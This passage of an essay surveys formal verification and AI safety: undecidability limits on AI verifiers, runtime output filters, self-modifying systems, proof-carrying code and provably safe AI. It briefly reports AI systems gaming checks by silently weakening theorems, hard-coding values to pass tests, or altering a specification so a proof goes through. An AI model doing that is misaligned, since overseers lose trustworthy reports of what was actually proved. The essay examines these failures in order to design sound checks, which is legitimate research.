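If A is accurate, it never calls this program correct, so the program sorts every list correctly.

A similar construction works even for some decidable questions. For any number n, they describe a program that asks A whether it will itself run for more than n steps. If A answers yes, the program stops, and otherwise it loops forever. A short proof shows that if A is accurate, the program runs for more than n steps. But A cannot answer yes much before n steps have passed, because the program would then stop within n steps, making the answer false. If n is a trillion, A needs almost a trillion steps to reach a conclusion that people who trust A can prove in a paragraph.

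### An AI that gives calibrated answers

Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether an AI could avoid the limit by making occasional mistakes. Their system A always stops but makes random choices, so it may give different answers for the same program on different runs. Let p be the probability that A answers "halts" for a given program. They call A calibrated if, whenever p is above 0, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt".

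The hard program for such a system runs A on the program's own text repeatedly until a statistical test indicates whether p is above or below one half. The test has at most a 1% chance of error unless p is exactly one half. The program then loops forever if the test indicates that p is above one half, and stops if it indicates that p is below.

| Value of p | What the program does | Halting probability that calibration requires |
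|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | runs forever with probability at least 0.99 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | halts with probability at most 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | halts with probability at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | halts with probability at least 0.99 | none |

Only p = 0 is consistent with calibration. So A never answers "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

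The theorem as stated is slightly stronger: A must abstain every time. The proof doesn't establish this, because it omits the case where A answers "does not halt". With a tolerance of 0.25, A could give that wrong answer about a quarter of the time and still count as calibrated. The main conclusion holds, because A would never give the right answer.

The definition is a more serious weakness. Suppose A answers "halts" one time in five and otherwise abstains. The program would then halt with probability at least 0.99, so A would almost always be right when it answered. Under the definition, A is still miscalibrated, because 0.2 is too far from 0.99. If accuracy required only that at least 99% of a system's answers be right, A could solve this problem.

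### How much the result shows about AI

People can prove that `godel_program` stops if A is accurate. A may be able to prove the same conditional statement, but it cannot then answer "well-behaved", because that answer would make the program loop. People can safely conclude that the program stops because its behavior doesn't depend on their answer, and a second AI that trusted A could do the same. If the program's behavior depended on a particular mathematician's answer instead of A's, that mathematician would have to abstain. The gap is therefore between whoever supplies the answer the program uses and everyone else, whether human or machine. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the Lucas–Penrose argument, which holds that human minds can do what no machine can.

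The people's conclusion also depends on A being accurate. If A wrongly classifies `godel_program` as well-behaved, the program loops forever, but they believe they have proved that it stops.

`godel_program` contains a complete copy of A and does the opposite of what A predicts. Nothing in the theorem suggests that A would have trouble with a sorting library or an operating system. Panigrahy and Sharan say their result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They speculate that programs which call the AI about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI grows more general. But such a call causes trouble only if the program then acts to make the AI's answer wrong.

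A's developers could train a new version, A′, to recognize `godel_program` and give the right answer, but A′ would still be unable to solve a version of the program that consults A′ instead of A. In this sense the limit binds every AI, however capable. Under the definition, a single unsolved problem means a system lacks human-level reasoning, even if it outperforms every mathematician on everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to looser definitions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning, which could still be useful in practice.

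### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat alignment as a specification. A judge program J checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and an AI is aligned if J accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They infer that developers should assemble an AI from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties, and make sure that it always halts, instead of building an arbitrary AI and trying to verify it afterwards.

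An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input has L bits, its alignment is decidable, because one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. But even for 1,000 bits, about twenty words of text, there are roughly 10^301 inputs, far too many to check.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes other properties, including alignment, decidable. That is true when the inputs have a fixed size, as in this example, but not in general. The program `late_error` always halts, and its correctness is still undecidable.

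Their better idea is to check each output as the system produces it. With a limit on running time, the design looks like this:

```
filtered(i):
    run M on i for at most n steps
    if M has stopped with output o and J(i, o) is true:
        return o
    else:
        return a default output that J accepts for i
```

If J always stops and a suitable default exists for every input, `filtered` always returns an output that J accepts. This holds for every program M, including an AI that nobody understands. Whether M would behave acceptably without the filter may be undecidable, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the answer.

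Despite the guarantee, a filter that returns the default most of the time is useless, and Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining J. J also examines one output at a time, whereas an AI agent takes many actions in a row. A language model on its own stops because its operators limit the length of its answers, but an agent that calls the model in an outer loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter for the whole agent, or a reward that falls with time until continuing is never worthwhile. The counter is safer because it works whether or not the reward influences the AI. Melo and colleagues concede that a system that always halts may still be impractical to verify, or may be verifiable but misaligned.

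### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't solve the problem. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about statements that are true in every finite structure.

A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as five computers and a list of which are connected. A first-order sentence makes a claim about such a structure using the relations, words like "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every object" and "there is an object". For example, "Every computer is connected to another computer" is true of some networks and false of others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

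The proof reduces the halting problem to a question about finite structures. For any program M and input w, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run of M on w, with some objects representing moments in time and others representing memory cells. The sentence specifies the initial contents of the memory, that each moment follows from the one before by the rules of M, and that M has halted at some moment. A finite structure can satisfy this sentence only if M halts on w, so if M never halts, the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list that negation, confirming that M never halts. Running M alongside the algorithm would therefore decide the halting problem.

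Gumbau Mezquita treats each possible arrangement of hardware and environment as a finite structure. He accepts that safety in one fixed arrangement can be decided by exhaustive search, though the search may take too long to be practical. But an AI that will run on many machines, or change its own configuration, has to be safe in every possible arrangement. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide every question about whether a property holds in all finite structures.

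The disagreement is therefore about whether the goal is to certify every possible system or one given system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method for all sentences, but a particular sentence may still have a proof that covers every finite structure at once, just as Hoare's proof uses a single invariant to cover the division program for every x and y. Gumbau Mezquita's argument against finite verification covers verifiers that check one arrangement, whose results don't carry over to others, and verifiers that settle every claim about all arrangements. It omits verifiers that prove some claims about all arrangements and give no answer on the rest, as Dafny does. The paper's main theorem rules out only a procedure that is infallible, complete and tractable at once, so it is compatible with a sound but incomplete verifier.

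Gumbau Mezquita also shows that if a verifier only observes a system's behavior on finitely many inputs, another system can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The paper's claim that this limits every algorithmic verifier has a similar gap, because a verifier can also read the program's text. That is how a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

### Systems that modify themselves

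The more original part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper is about an AI that rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an update rule, an algorithm that turns the text of one version into that of the next. The theorem is that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and what the new version computes must depend only on what the old version computed. A program that never stops on any input must also count as unsafe, both before and after the update. Under these conditions, keeping the same safety status after the update is a nontrivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

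Gumbau Mezquita then draws two conclusions that do not follow from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even when the current version is known to be. The second is that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, which the paper equates with a narrow AI instead of a general one.

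The paper's example is a counterexample to the first. In it, a program is safe if it stops on every input, and the update makes the program run forever on every input except 0. Every updated program is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right about the next version. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can decide whether the *current* version is safe.

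A small example refutes the second conclusion. Suppose a program counts as safe if it returns 0 on input 0. Each update adds 2 to the number the program returns on input 1. If that number was odd before the update, the update also makes the program return 1 on input 0. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe and satisfies the theorem's other conditions. But if the first version returns 0 on both inputs, later versions return 2, 4, 6 and so on for input 1 and still return 0 on input 0. The system never stops changing, but it is provably always safe because each update preserves a simple invariant, that the program returns 0 on input 0 and an even number on input 1.

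Gumbau Mezquita allows that a system escapes the theorem if it may modify itself only through a small, fixed set of changes, but adds that this reduces its capacity for self-improvement. The filter of Melo and colleagues suggests a less restrictive option. Its guarantee holds for any M, so M can rewrite itself in any way, provided that it cannot alter the filter, the time limit or J.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using another AI as the supervisor doesn't help. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations, and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, so Yampolskiy's regress recurs with AI supervisors. This argument assumes that a supervisor must work out for itself everything the supervised system might do. A proof checker doesn't have to, because it only checks the steps of a proof it is given. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof checking as a practical option,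 in which the AI supplies a proof of safety before it acts, but objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The AI would also have to stop for a new check after every self-modification, which takes time, and the paper adds that these repeated checks come with no general guarantee of correctness.

The paper also concedes that "a single fixed instant" of a general AI can be verified, although no algorithm can extend that result through every possible change. For a given system, the remaining obstacle is finding the proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a later paper by Yampolskiy, quotes the practical objection that advanced AI is likely to be so complex that proving it safe by hand may not be feasible, and that people would have to repeat the work for every version of the code. This objection holds as long as people have to write the proofs.

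## The view that AI can write the program and its proof together

On this view, undecidability hardly matters in practice because an AI system that writes a program can also write its proof. The theorem is about a verifier that has to judge every program it receives, including programs constructed to defeat it. An author can choose which program to write, so someone who needs a sorting program never has to find out whether `late_error` is correct. They can write a different one.

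### Choosing a program that is easy to prove

The two programs that showed correctness to be undecidable, `slow_start` and `late_error`, each contain an arbitrary program M, which contributes nothing to the sorting. An author can simply leave M out:

```
sort(list):
    if list is empty: return the empty list
    return insert(first of list, sort(rest of list))

insert(x, list):
    if list is empty: return the list containing only x
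    if x ≤ first of list: return x followed by list
    return first of list followed by insert(x, rest of list)
```

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The first step is to show that `insert` works when its list is in ascending order. If the list is empty or x is no greater than its first element, x can go in front. Otherwise, by induction, `insert` works on the rest of the list, which is shorter, and returns x and the remaining numbers in ascending order. The first element is no greater than any of these, so it can go back in front. No branch loses or duplicates a number. The same induction works for `sort`, which sorts the rest of the list and then inserts the one number left out. Every recursive call receives a shorter list, so both functions stop.

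This program is slow. In the worst case, it needs about half a trillion comparisons to sort a million numbers. An author who needs more speed can use a faster method and write a longer proof. Infinitely many programs meet the sorting specification, and some cannot be proved correct in a given proof system, but the author needs only one that can be.

An AI can't choose which program to write when the question is whether an existing program is correct. A company can ask an AI to replace its old payroll software with software that can be proved correct, but that proof wouldn't establish whether last year's payslips were right.

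### Generating, checking and repairing

In a typical setup, people first settle the specification. A language model then writes the code, the loop invariants and any proof the checker requires. The checker either accepts the result or returns an error, which may identify a condition the solver could not prove or a goal the proof leaves open. The model uses the error to revise its work, then submits it again. The system releases only what the checker accepts, and stops when it runs out of time or money.

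Suppose the model writes Hoare's division program with r ≥ 0 as its only invariant. The verifier reports that x = q·y + r might not hold when the loop ends, so the model adds that equation to the invariant, which fixes the error. If the specification allowed y to be 0, the verifier would report that r might not decrease, and no change to the code or the invariant would help, because no program can meet that specification. The model could still get its work accepted by adding y > 0 to the precondition, but it would then have proved the program correct for a different specification. Using verifier errors to guide repairs is therefore reliable only if the model cannot change the specification, or if people review every change to it.

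In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of CertiRocq, a compiler verified in Rocq, warns that in practice language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The same developer used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one of the compiler's transformations correct. The proof ran to about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The model planned the argument, wrote helper lemmas, compiled them and used the error messages to fix its mistakes, sometimes for many hours without supervision. It adapted an expert's technique from the proof of a similar transformation, which the developer supplied. The developer wrote none of the proof code, but explained the reasoning in plain language when the model got stuck.

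### Why nobody has to trust the proof writer

The idea of accepting untrusted code because it comes with a proof is older than language models. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considered an operating system that must run an untrusted program in its own memory, where a mistake could corrupt the whole system. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys it. The operating system then computes, from the code it received, the logical condition under which that code is safe, and checks whether the proof establishes that condition. If it does, the code can run at full speed with no further checks.

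If someone tampers with the code in transit, the condition usually changes too, so the old proof no longer fits and the operating system rejects the package. If the proof still fits, it proves that the altered code is safe. An altered proof is likewise either invalid or another valid proof. The operating system doesn't need signatures or trust in the sender, because it doesn't matter who wrote the code or why.

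Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Filters written by hand in assembly language, with proofs attached, ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a popular interpreted language that checked safety at run time. The proof checker fit in a couple of pages of code. The policy covered only safety, such as reading no forbidden memory, so a filter could pass and still select the wrong packets.

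Necula considered it very difficult in general to find loop invariants strong enough for the proofs, and doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size. One remedy was to let the program's author alter the code, for instance by adding a check that an array index is in bounds before the program uses it. The check slows the program slightly but makes it easy to prove that no access goes out of bounds.

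An AI can take the place of the stranger. It may guess, misunderstand the task or even try to deceive, but the checker accepts its work only with a valid proof of the statement that people fixed beforehand. Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers remains, but it starts from this checker, which is small enough for people to read, instead of from the AI.

### Languages in which every program stops

An author can also choose a language that rules out some errors. In *Total Functional Programming* (2004), David Turner proposed a style of programming that excludes non-termination. Languages usually enforce this by letting a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. Both functions in the sorting program above obey that rule, and a compiler can confirm this from the program's text. Programs meant to run forever, such as operating systems, need a separate mechanism. In *Church's Thesis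 and Functional Programming* (2006), Turner allows for them through "codata", potentially endless structures that a program produces piece by piece.

Such a language cannot express everything. Number its programs, and let `eval(p, n)` be the result of running program number p on input n. If the language could express `eval`, it could also express this:

```
twisted(n):
    return eval(n, n) + 1
```

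Let t be the number of `twisted`. Then `twisted(t)` equals `eval(t, t) + 1`, which is `twisted(t) + 1`, and no number is one greater than itself. So the language cannot express `eval`, even though `eval` always stops. A mailing-list post, *on termination*, gives this argument for any language whose programs all stop. The argument requires programs to be coded as numbers or something similar, and a commenter on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) complains that this assumption is often left unstated.

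An author may give up very little, depending on the language. Turner cites Gödel's 1958 result that a simple language of this kind can express every function on whole numbers that can be proved in first-order arithmetic to stop on every input. Anyone who already intends to prove termination will rarely need other functions. However, the result does not guarantee that the language can express a particular way of computing a function, so a fast program may need rewriting to fit the rules. According to the seminar abstract *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, Turner observed that most programs already have a suitable form.

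Guaranteed termination doesn't make a program correct. The division program can be written in such a language if its loop is limited to x passes, which is enough whenever y is greater than 0. Programmers call a limit like this "fuel". Given x = 17 and y = 0, the program stops after 17 passes and returns quotient 17 and remainder 17, which is wrong. A total language spares the author from proving termination, but the rest of the proof still depends on choosing a suitable program.

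### Finding the invariant

For programs with loops, the rest of the proof depends largely on invariants. Cook (1978) showed in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* that every correct loop has a suitable invariant if the assertion language is expressive enough. This invariant describes exactly the states the loop can reach from a permitted start after zero or more passes. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, the program is in one of these states, so if the program is partially correct, the postcondition follows.

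After k passes of the division program's loop, q = k and r = x − k·y, with r still at least 0. Replacing k with q gives the invariant in Hoare's proof, x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0.

Ordinary arithmetic can describe the set of states that any given loop can reach, because it can encode a whole finite run as a number. If multiplication is removed and only addition is kept, the truths of arithmetic become decidable, but it can no longer describe the reachable states of every loop.

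This construction is part of Cook's proof that Hoare's rules suffice once all true statements about the data are available. The textbook chapter *Completeness of the Hoare rules* calls this result relative completeness. Proving `late_error` correct requires the statement that M never halts on w, which may be unprovable. An author can avoid needing such statements by keeping M out of the program. Proving a typical sorting program correct requires only facts such as "if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c".

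### Searching for a program and a proof together

The exhaustive search that finds a proof for any provable program can in principle find the program too, without any insight. Given a specification and a sound proof system, it goes through all pairs of texts and checks whether the second proves that the first is a program meeting the specification. If any program has such a proof, the search finds a program and its proof.

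The statement that some program has a proof of correctness in a given proof system is only Σ1, because a single program and its proof confirm it. Kim's result that it is Σ3 to decide whether some program meets a specification does not rule out writing the two together, because that result concerns all correct programs, including those without a proof.

No algorithm can always tell when a specification has no verified program. Suppose the specification for a given program M and input w is to return a number n such that M halts on w within n steps. If M halts after a million steps, the program that returns 1,000,000 meets the specification, and a record of M's run proves it. If M never halts, no program meets the specification. An algorithm that could always tell whether a verified program exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

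Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, show that an AI that proposes candidates to a checker, with any computable budget, will wrongly report failure on infinitely many problems that have an answer. Its reported successes are always right, because the checker has confirmed them. If it were wrong on only finitely many problems, a programmer could add a list of the exceptions and obtain an algorithm that decides an undecidable question. This holds however good the AI is, because its quality affects only the order in which candidates arrive.

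In practice, though, the time needed to find a proof depends almost entirely on the order in which candidates are tried. There are about 10^30 texts of 100 bits, and a useful proof is far longer than that. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, note that splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. If a proof of 100 bits consists of two independent halves, searching for each half separately takes about 2 × 10^15 attempts instead of 10^30. Programmers already divide their work into small functions, and each function can have its own specification and proof. An AI that can guess a good division, or a likely invariant, may finish in an hour a search that would otherwise take billions of years.

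### When choosing another program does not help

For some specifications, every correct program is out of reach of the proof system. Let S be a sound proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and consider this specification:

> Return 1 if S is consistent, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a program must return 1 if the proof system S is consistent, meaning that S never proves a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. Since S is sound, it is consistent, so the trivial program that always returns 1 is correct. But proving this in S would amount to proving in S that S is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

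A more elaborate program doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose S proved some program P correct. P would stop with an output, and S could prove what that output was by tracing the run step by step. If the output were 1, S would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do. If it were 0, S would have proved its own inconsistency, which is false. So the search over programs and proofs runs forever, even though a correct program is one line long.

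The difficulty with `late_error` came from one badly chosen program, so a plain sort avoided it. Changing the program doesn't help here, because any proof that it meets the specification has to settle whether S is consistent. Someone confident that S is consistent can add that as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial, but a proof checker can't determine whether adding it is justified.

Less artificial specifications can raise the same problem. If a program must return a pair of twin primes above any given number, proving that it always does so also proves that there are infinitely many twin primes. The author can weaken the specification, for example by allowing the program to answer "none found" after a fixed number of steps. Whoever needs the program then has to decide whether that is good enough. Specifications for payroll or file storage seldom contain such questions, which is the main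 reason to think that the theorem seldom stops authors from writing programs they can prove correct.

### The case for cheap proofs

If undecidability doesn't rule out verified software, its scarcity must have a practical cause. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, attributes it to cost. The 2009 version of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. For most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

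Kleppmann predicts that AI will change this calculation by making proofs much cheaper and by producing so much code that people would rather have a proof than review it all. Writing proofs also suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects made-up steps and the model has to try again. Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at the generated code, as they already ignore the machine code that compilers produce. The hard part would then be making sure the specification matches what people want. He considers that progress, since writing a specification takes far less work than writing a proof by hand.

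In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes a related case that also relies on a small kernel to check whatever the AI writes. He adds that the verifier should be open source and independent, because a company that sells both the AI and the verifier has a conflict of interest. He told Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that by October 2026 Lean had two proof checkers that were themselves verified.

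His essay also suggests a way to make specifications easier. People and an AI write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. Equivalence is undecidable for arbitrary pairs of programs, but the AI chooses the fast program and can develop it from the slow one in small steps, proving each one. An AI has already produced a Lean version of the compression library zlib with a proof that decompression recovers the original data. The proof covers only data under a gigabyte because the AI put a fuel limit in it.

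De Moura argues that tests are a poor target for a capable AI. He says a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. A proof covers all inputs, so hard-coding values would fail. But an AI can exploit a weak specification just as it can exploit a weak test, so his claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" goes too far.

De Moura also criticizes automated solvers that return only pass or fail, because an AI learns little from a bare failure and a new version of the solver may break old proofs. Lean, by contrast, shows the remaining goal after each step. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in this comparison. Which design suits AI better would have to be tested by measurement.

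### Provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proof-carrying code to AI systems themselves. They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety requirements. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would extract these algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. People would control the specification and the checker. They wouldn't have to understand the proofs, which might be enormous, because a checker for standard mathematics can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

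In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement true in all models has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful enough adversary may find.

For a strictly finite machine, the conclusion is right, because a complete list of the states it can reach is a proof of safety. But that list may be too long for anyone to write down, and there may be no shorter proof. So a system may be safe even though nobody can ever prove it. Failing to find a proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an attack exists.

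*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The world model is necessary because a requirement like "do not injure anyone" depends on what happens after the AI produces an output, whereas "sort this list" concerns only inputs and outputs. Where people's behavior is too complex to predict, the model can allow a range of behavior, and the verifier has to establish safety for all of it.

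If the verifier cannot prove that nothing can go wrong, it may still prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, or give an estimate that improves with more computation. It may also certify a single output instead of the AI that produced it, much like the filter of Melo and colleagues. A project of this kind can therefore make progress without deciding every case.

Any such guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

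They answer doubts about whether such accurate models are possible by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must already have a good model of the world. That is some reason for optimism, but a verifier needs a model that is accurate, or errs on the side of caution, for everything the AI might do, while an AI pursuing a plan needs one that is accurate only for that plan and can correct mistakes on the way.

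## The view that the specification is the real limit

Proofs about ordinary software, like those about an AI's effects on the world, rest on assumptions they cannot establish. Even a perfect prover would leave open whether the specification describes what people want, and whether the machine and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes. On this view, those two questions are the main obstacle to correct software, ahead of undecidability and the difficulty of finding proofs. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification fits its purpose is separate from whether a program meets the specification. The fit depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can do little about it.

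### What a weak specification permits

Suppose someone asks an AI for a verified sorting program and gives the postcondition "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The table shows which outputs the specification still permits for the input 3, 1, 3 as its author adds conditions.

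| The output must be | An output that is still permitted |
|---|---|
| in ascending order | the empty list |
| in ascending order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| in ascending order, as long as the input, and made up of the same numbers, ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| in ascending order and a rearrangement of the input | only 1, 3, 3 |

A program that meets the last specification cannot return a wrong list of numbers, but it may still not do what the user wanted. If the list contains employees and the program sorts them by age, two 40-year-olds may come out in either order, though the user may have expected them to stay in alphabetical order. The specification also sets no limit on running time and doesn't forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to a stranger.

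Verified software in use can have similar gaps. The Lean version of zlib has a proof that decompression recovers the original data, but the same theorem would hold for a program that returned the data without compressing it.

A specification that demands too much is easier to notice than one that demands too little. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input in strictly ascending order. No program can satisfy it for the input 3, 1, 3, because the output would have to contain 3 twice. Every attempted proof fails, and somebody has to find out why. When a specification demands too little, the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake in the specification.

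### The informal step

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave an early version of this objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that the transition from the informal need for a program to the formal program itself "must necessarily be informal".

They also argued that a proof has value only if the program and the specification have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails, its developers either use the specification to change the program or use what they learned from the failure to change the specification, so the two are no longer independent. An AI that writes both from one reading of a request has this problem from the start.

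Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. De Millo and colleagues thought a real system's specification was often about as long as the system itself, and that it changed daily or even hourly.

Most of the paper by De Millo and colleagues defended a different claim, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, retelling and reusing its proof, and that nobody would ever do this with a 20,000-line proof about a program. That argument now looks weak, because a proof checker confirmed the seL4 kernel's proof, which is ten times as long, without anyone having to read it. They also predicted that no verifier would ever report success on a real program. That prediction was wrong, since a verifier did so for seL4. But the argument about the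 informal step doesn't depend on who reads the proof, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't weaken it.

The journal printed several replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote that bugs were usually easy to fix once found, but a mistake in the specification could force an extensive rewrite. Hill cited a survey of 69 organizations whose staff spent 48% of their hours maintaining and enhancing software. Enhancements for users, better documentation and recoding for efficiency took up 60% of that time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took up 17%. These figures include work done because users changed their minds, so they don't measure how often specifications were wrong.

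Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, argued in another of the letters that a formal specification is itself a kind of program. A verifier can show that the program and the specification agree, but never that either one does what the people who requested the system wanted. Turner also assumed that the specification must be about as long as the program. Sorting is a counterexample, since the same two conditions suffice however complicated the method is. When the specification is much shorter than the code, a proof leaves people much less to check.

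In a later note on a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) about the paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said the paper made some excellent observations. He complained that it contrasted sensible engineering without any verification with an unrealistic form of verification that only the most naive supporters advocated.

### Programs and physical machines

Even with a perfect specification, a proof about a program's text does not guarantee what the computer running it will do. Hoare had written that people could, in principle, deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, replied that this is true of algorithms, which are logical structures, but not of programs running on a computer, which are part of a physical process. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience. The proof of Hoare's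 division program, for instance, cannot rule out an overheated chip.

Ten researchers protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that Fetzer had attacked a parody of their field, because verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised just that. He objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance.

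In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise thought that Fetzer clearly distinguished a computer from a mathematical model of it, but that Fetzer's opponents sometimes confused the two. A correctness theorem is about the model, and it applies to a real computer to the extent that the model fits. Theorems about planets and bridges have the same limitation. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know how they work.

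Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verifying a physical program is literally impossible. A real program running on real hardware meets any specification that is always true, and the proof takes one step. Such a proof is worthless, though, because of the specification.

Fetzer's gap is real but usually the smaller of the two. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, remarks that programmers would be much better off if programs usually failed to meet their specifications because of machine errors. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reports that the developers of seL4 still test the parts assumed correct in the proof, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed and how it works with other software. They also test whether the kernel's interface is what they intended, which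 is a test of the specification.

### Programs that act on the world

McCarthy imagines a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's instructions to the information it receives, for example by requiring that it clear an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification requires that the airplanes land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, whether pilots obey, and whether any airplanes nearby aren't using the system. McCarthy calls the first specification illocutionary and the second perlocutionary, terms that philosophers of language use to distinguish ordering someone to do something from getting them to do it. Given a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes, it may be possible to prove that a program that meets the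 first specification will also meet the second, but the theory itself has to be checked by observation.

Proposals for provably safe AI need specifications about effects on the world, where theories are weakest. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. But whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. Predicting a sequence's effects would also require data about the body's starting state. In 2024, Google researchers mapped a cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the brain's volume, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Some harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so "never misinform anyone"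 has no obvious formal version.

Engineers have used formal methods for more modest aims. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used them on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The methods covered the logic of the design, but not the descent through the atmosphere or the chance of a defective transistor. A proof also may not describe the machine actually in use. Someone can check every step of a proof about a DNA synthesizer without knowing whether its wiring matches the design, and people using a chatbot over the internet can't see which program is answering them.

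These objections are strongest against a guarantee that depends on predicting harm accurately. They are weaker against a cautious guarantee, such as one that a synthesizer will make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that the software never departs from the list doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine would refuse many harmless sequences, though, and biologists would still have to judge the list by ordinary scientific evidence, which the proof wouldn't help them do.

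### Reading what an AI has proved

AI systems now write formal statements as well as proofs, and a small slip can change what a statement means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The obvious way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

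Buzzard proposes questions to ask before believing that an AI-written Lean file proves a result. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Another is whether the code compiles, which a computer can check if it has enough memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

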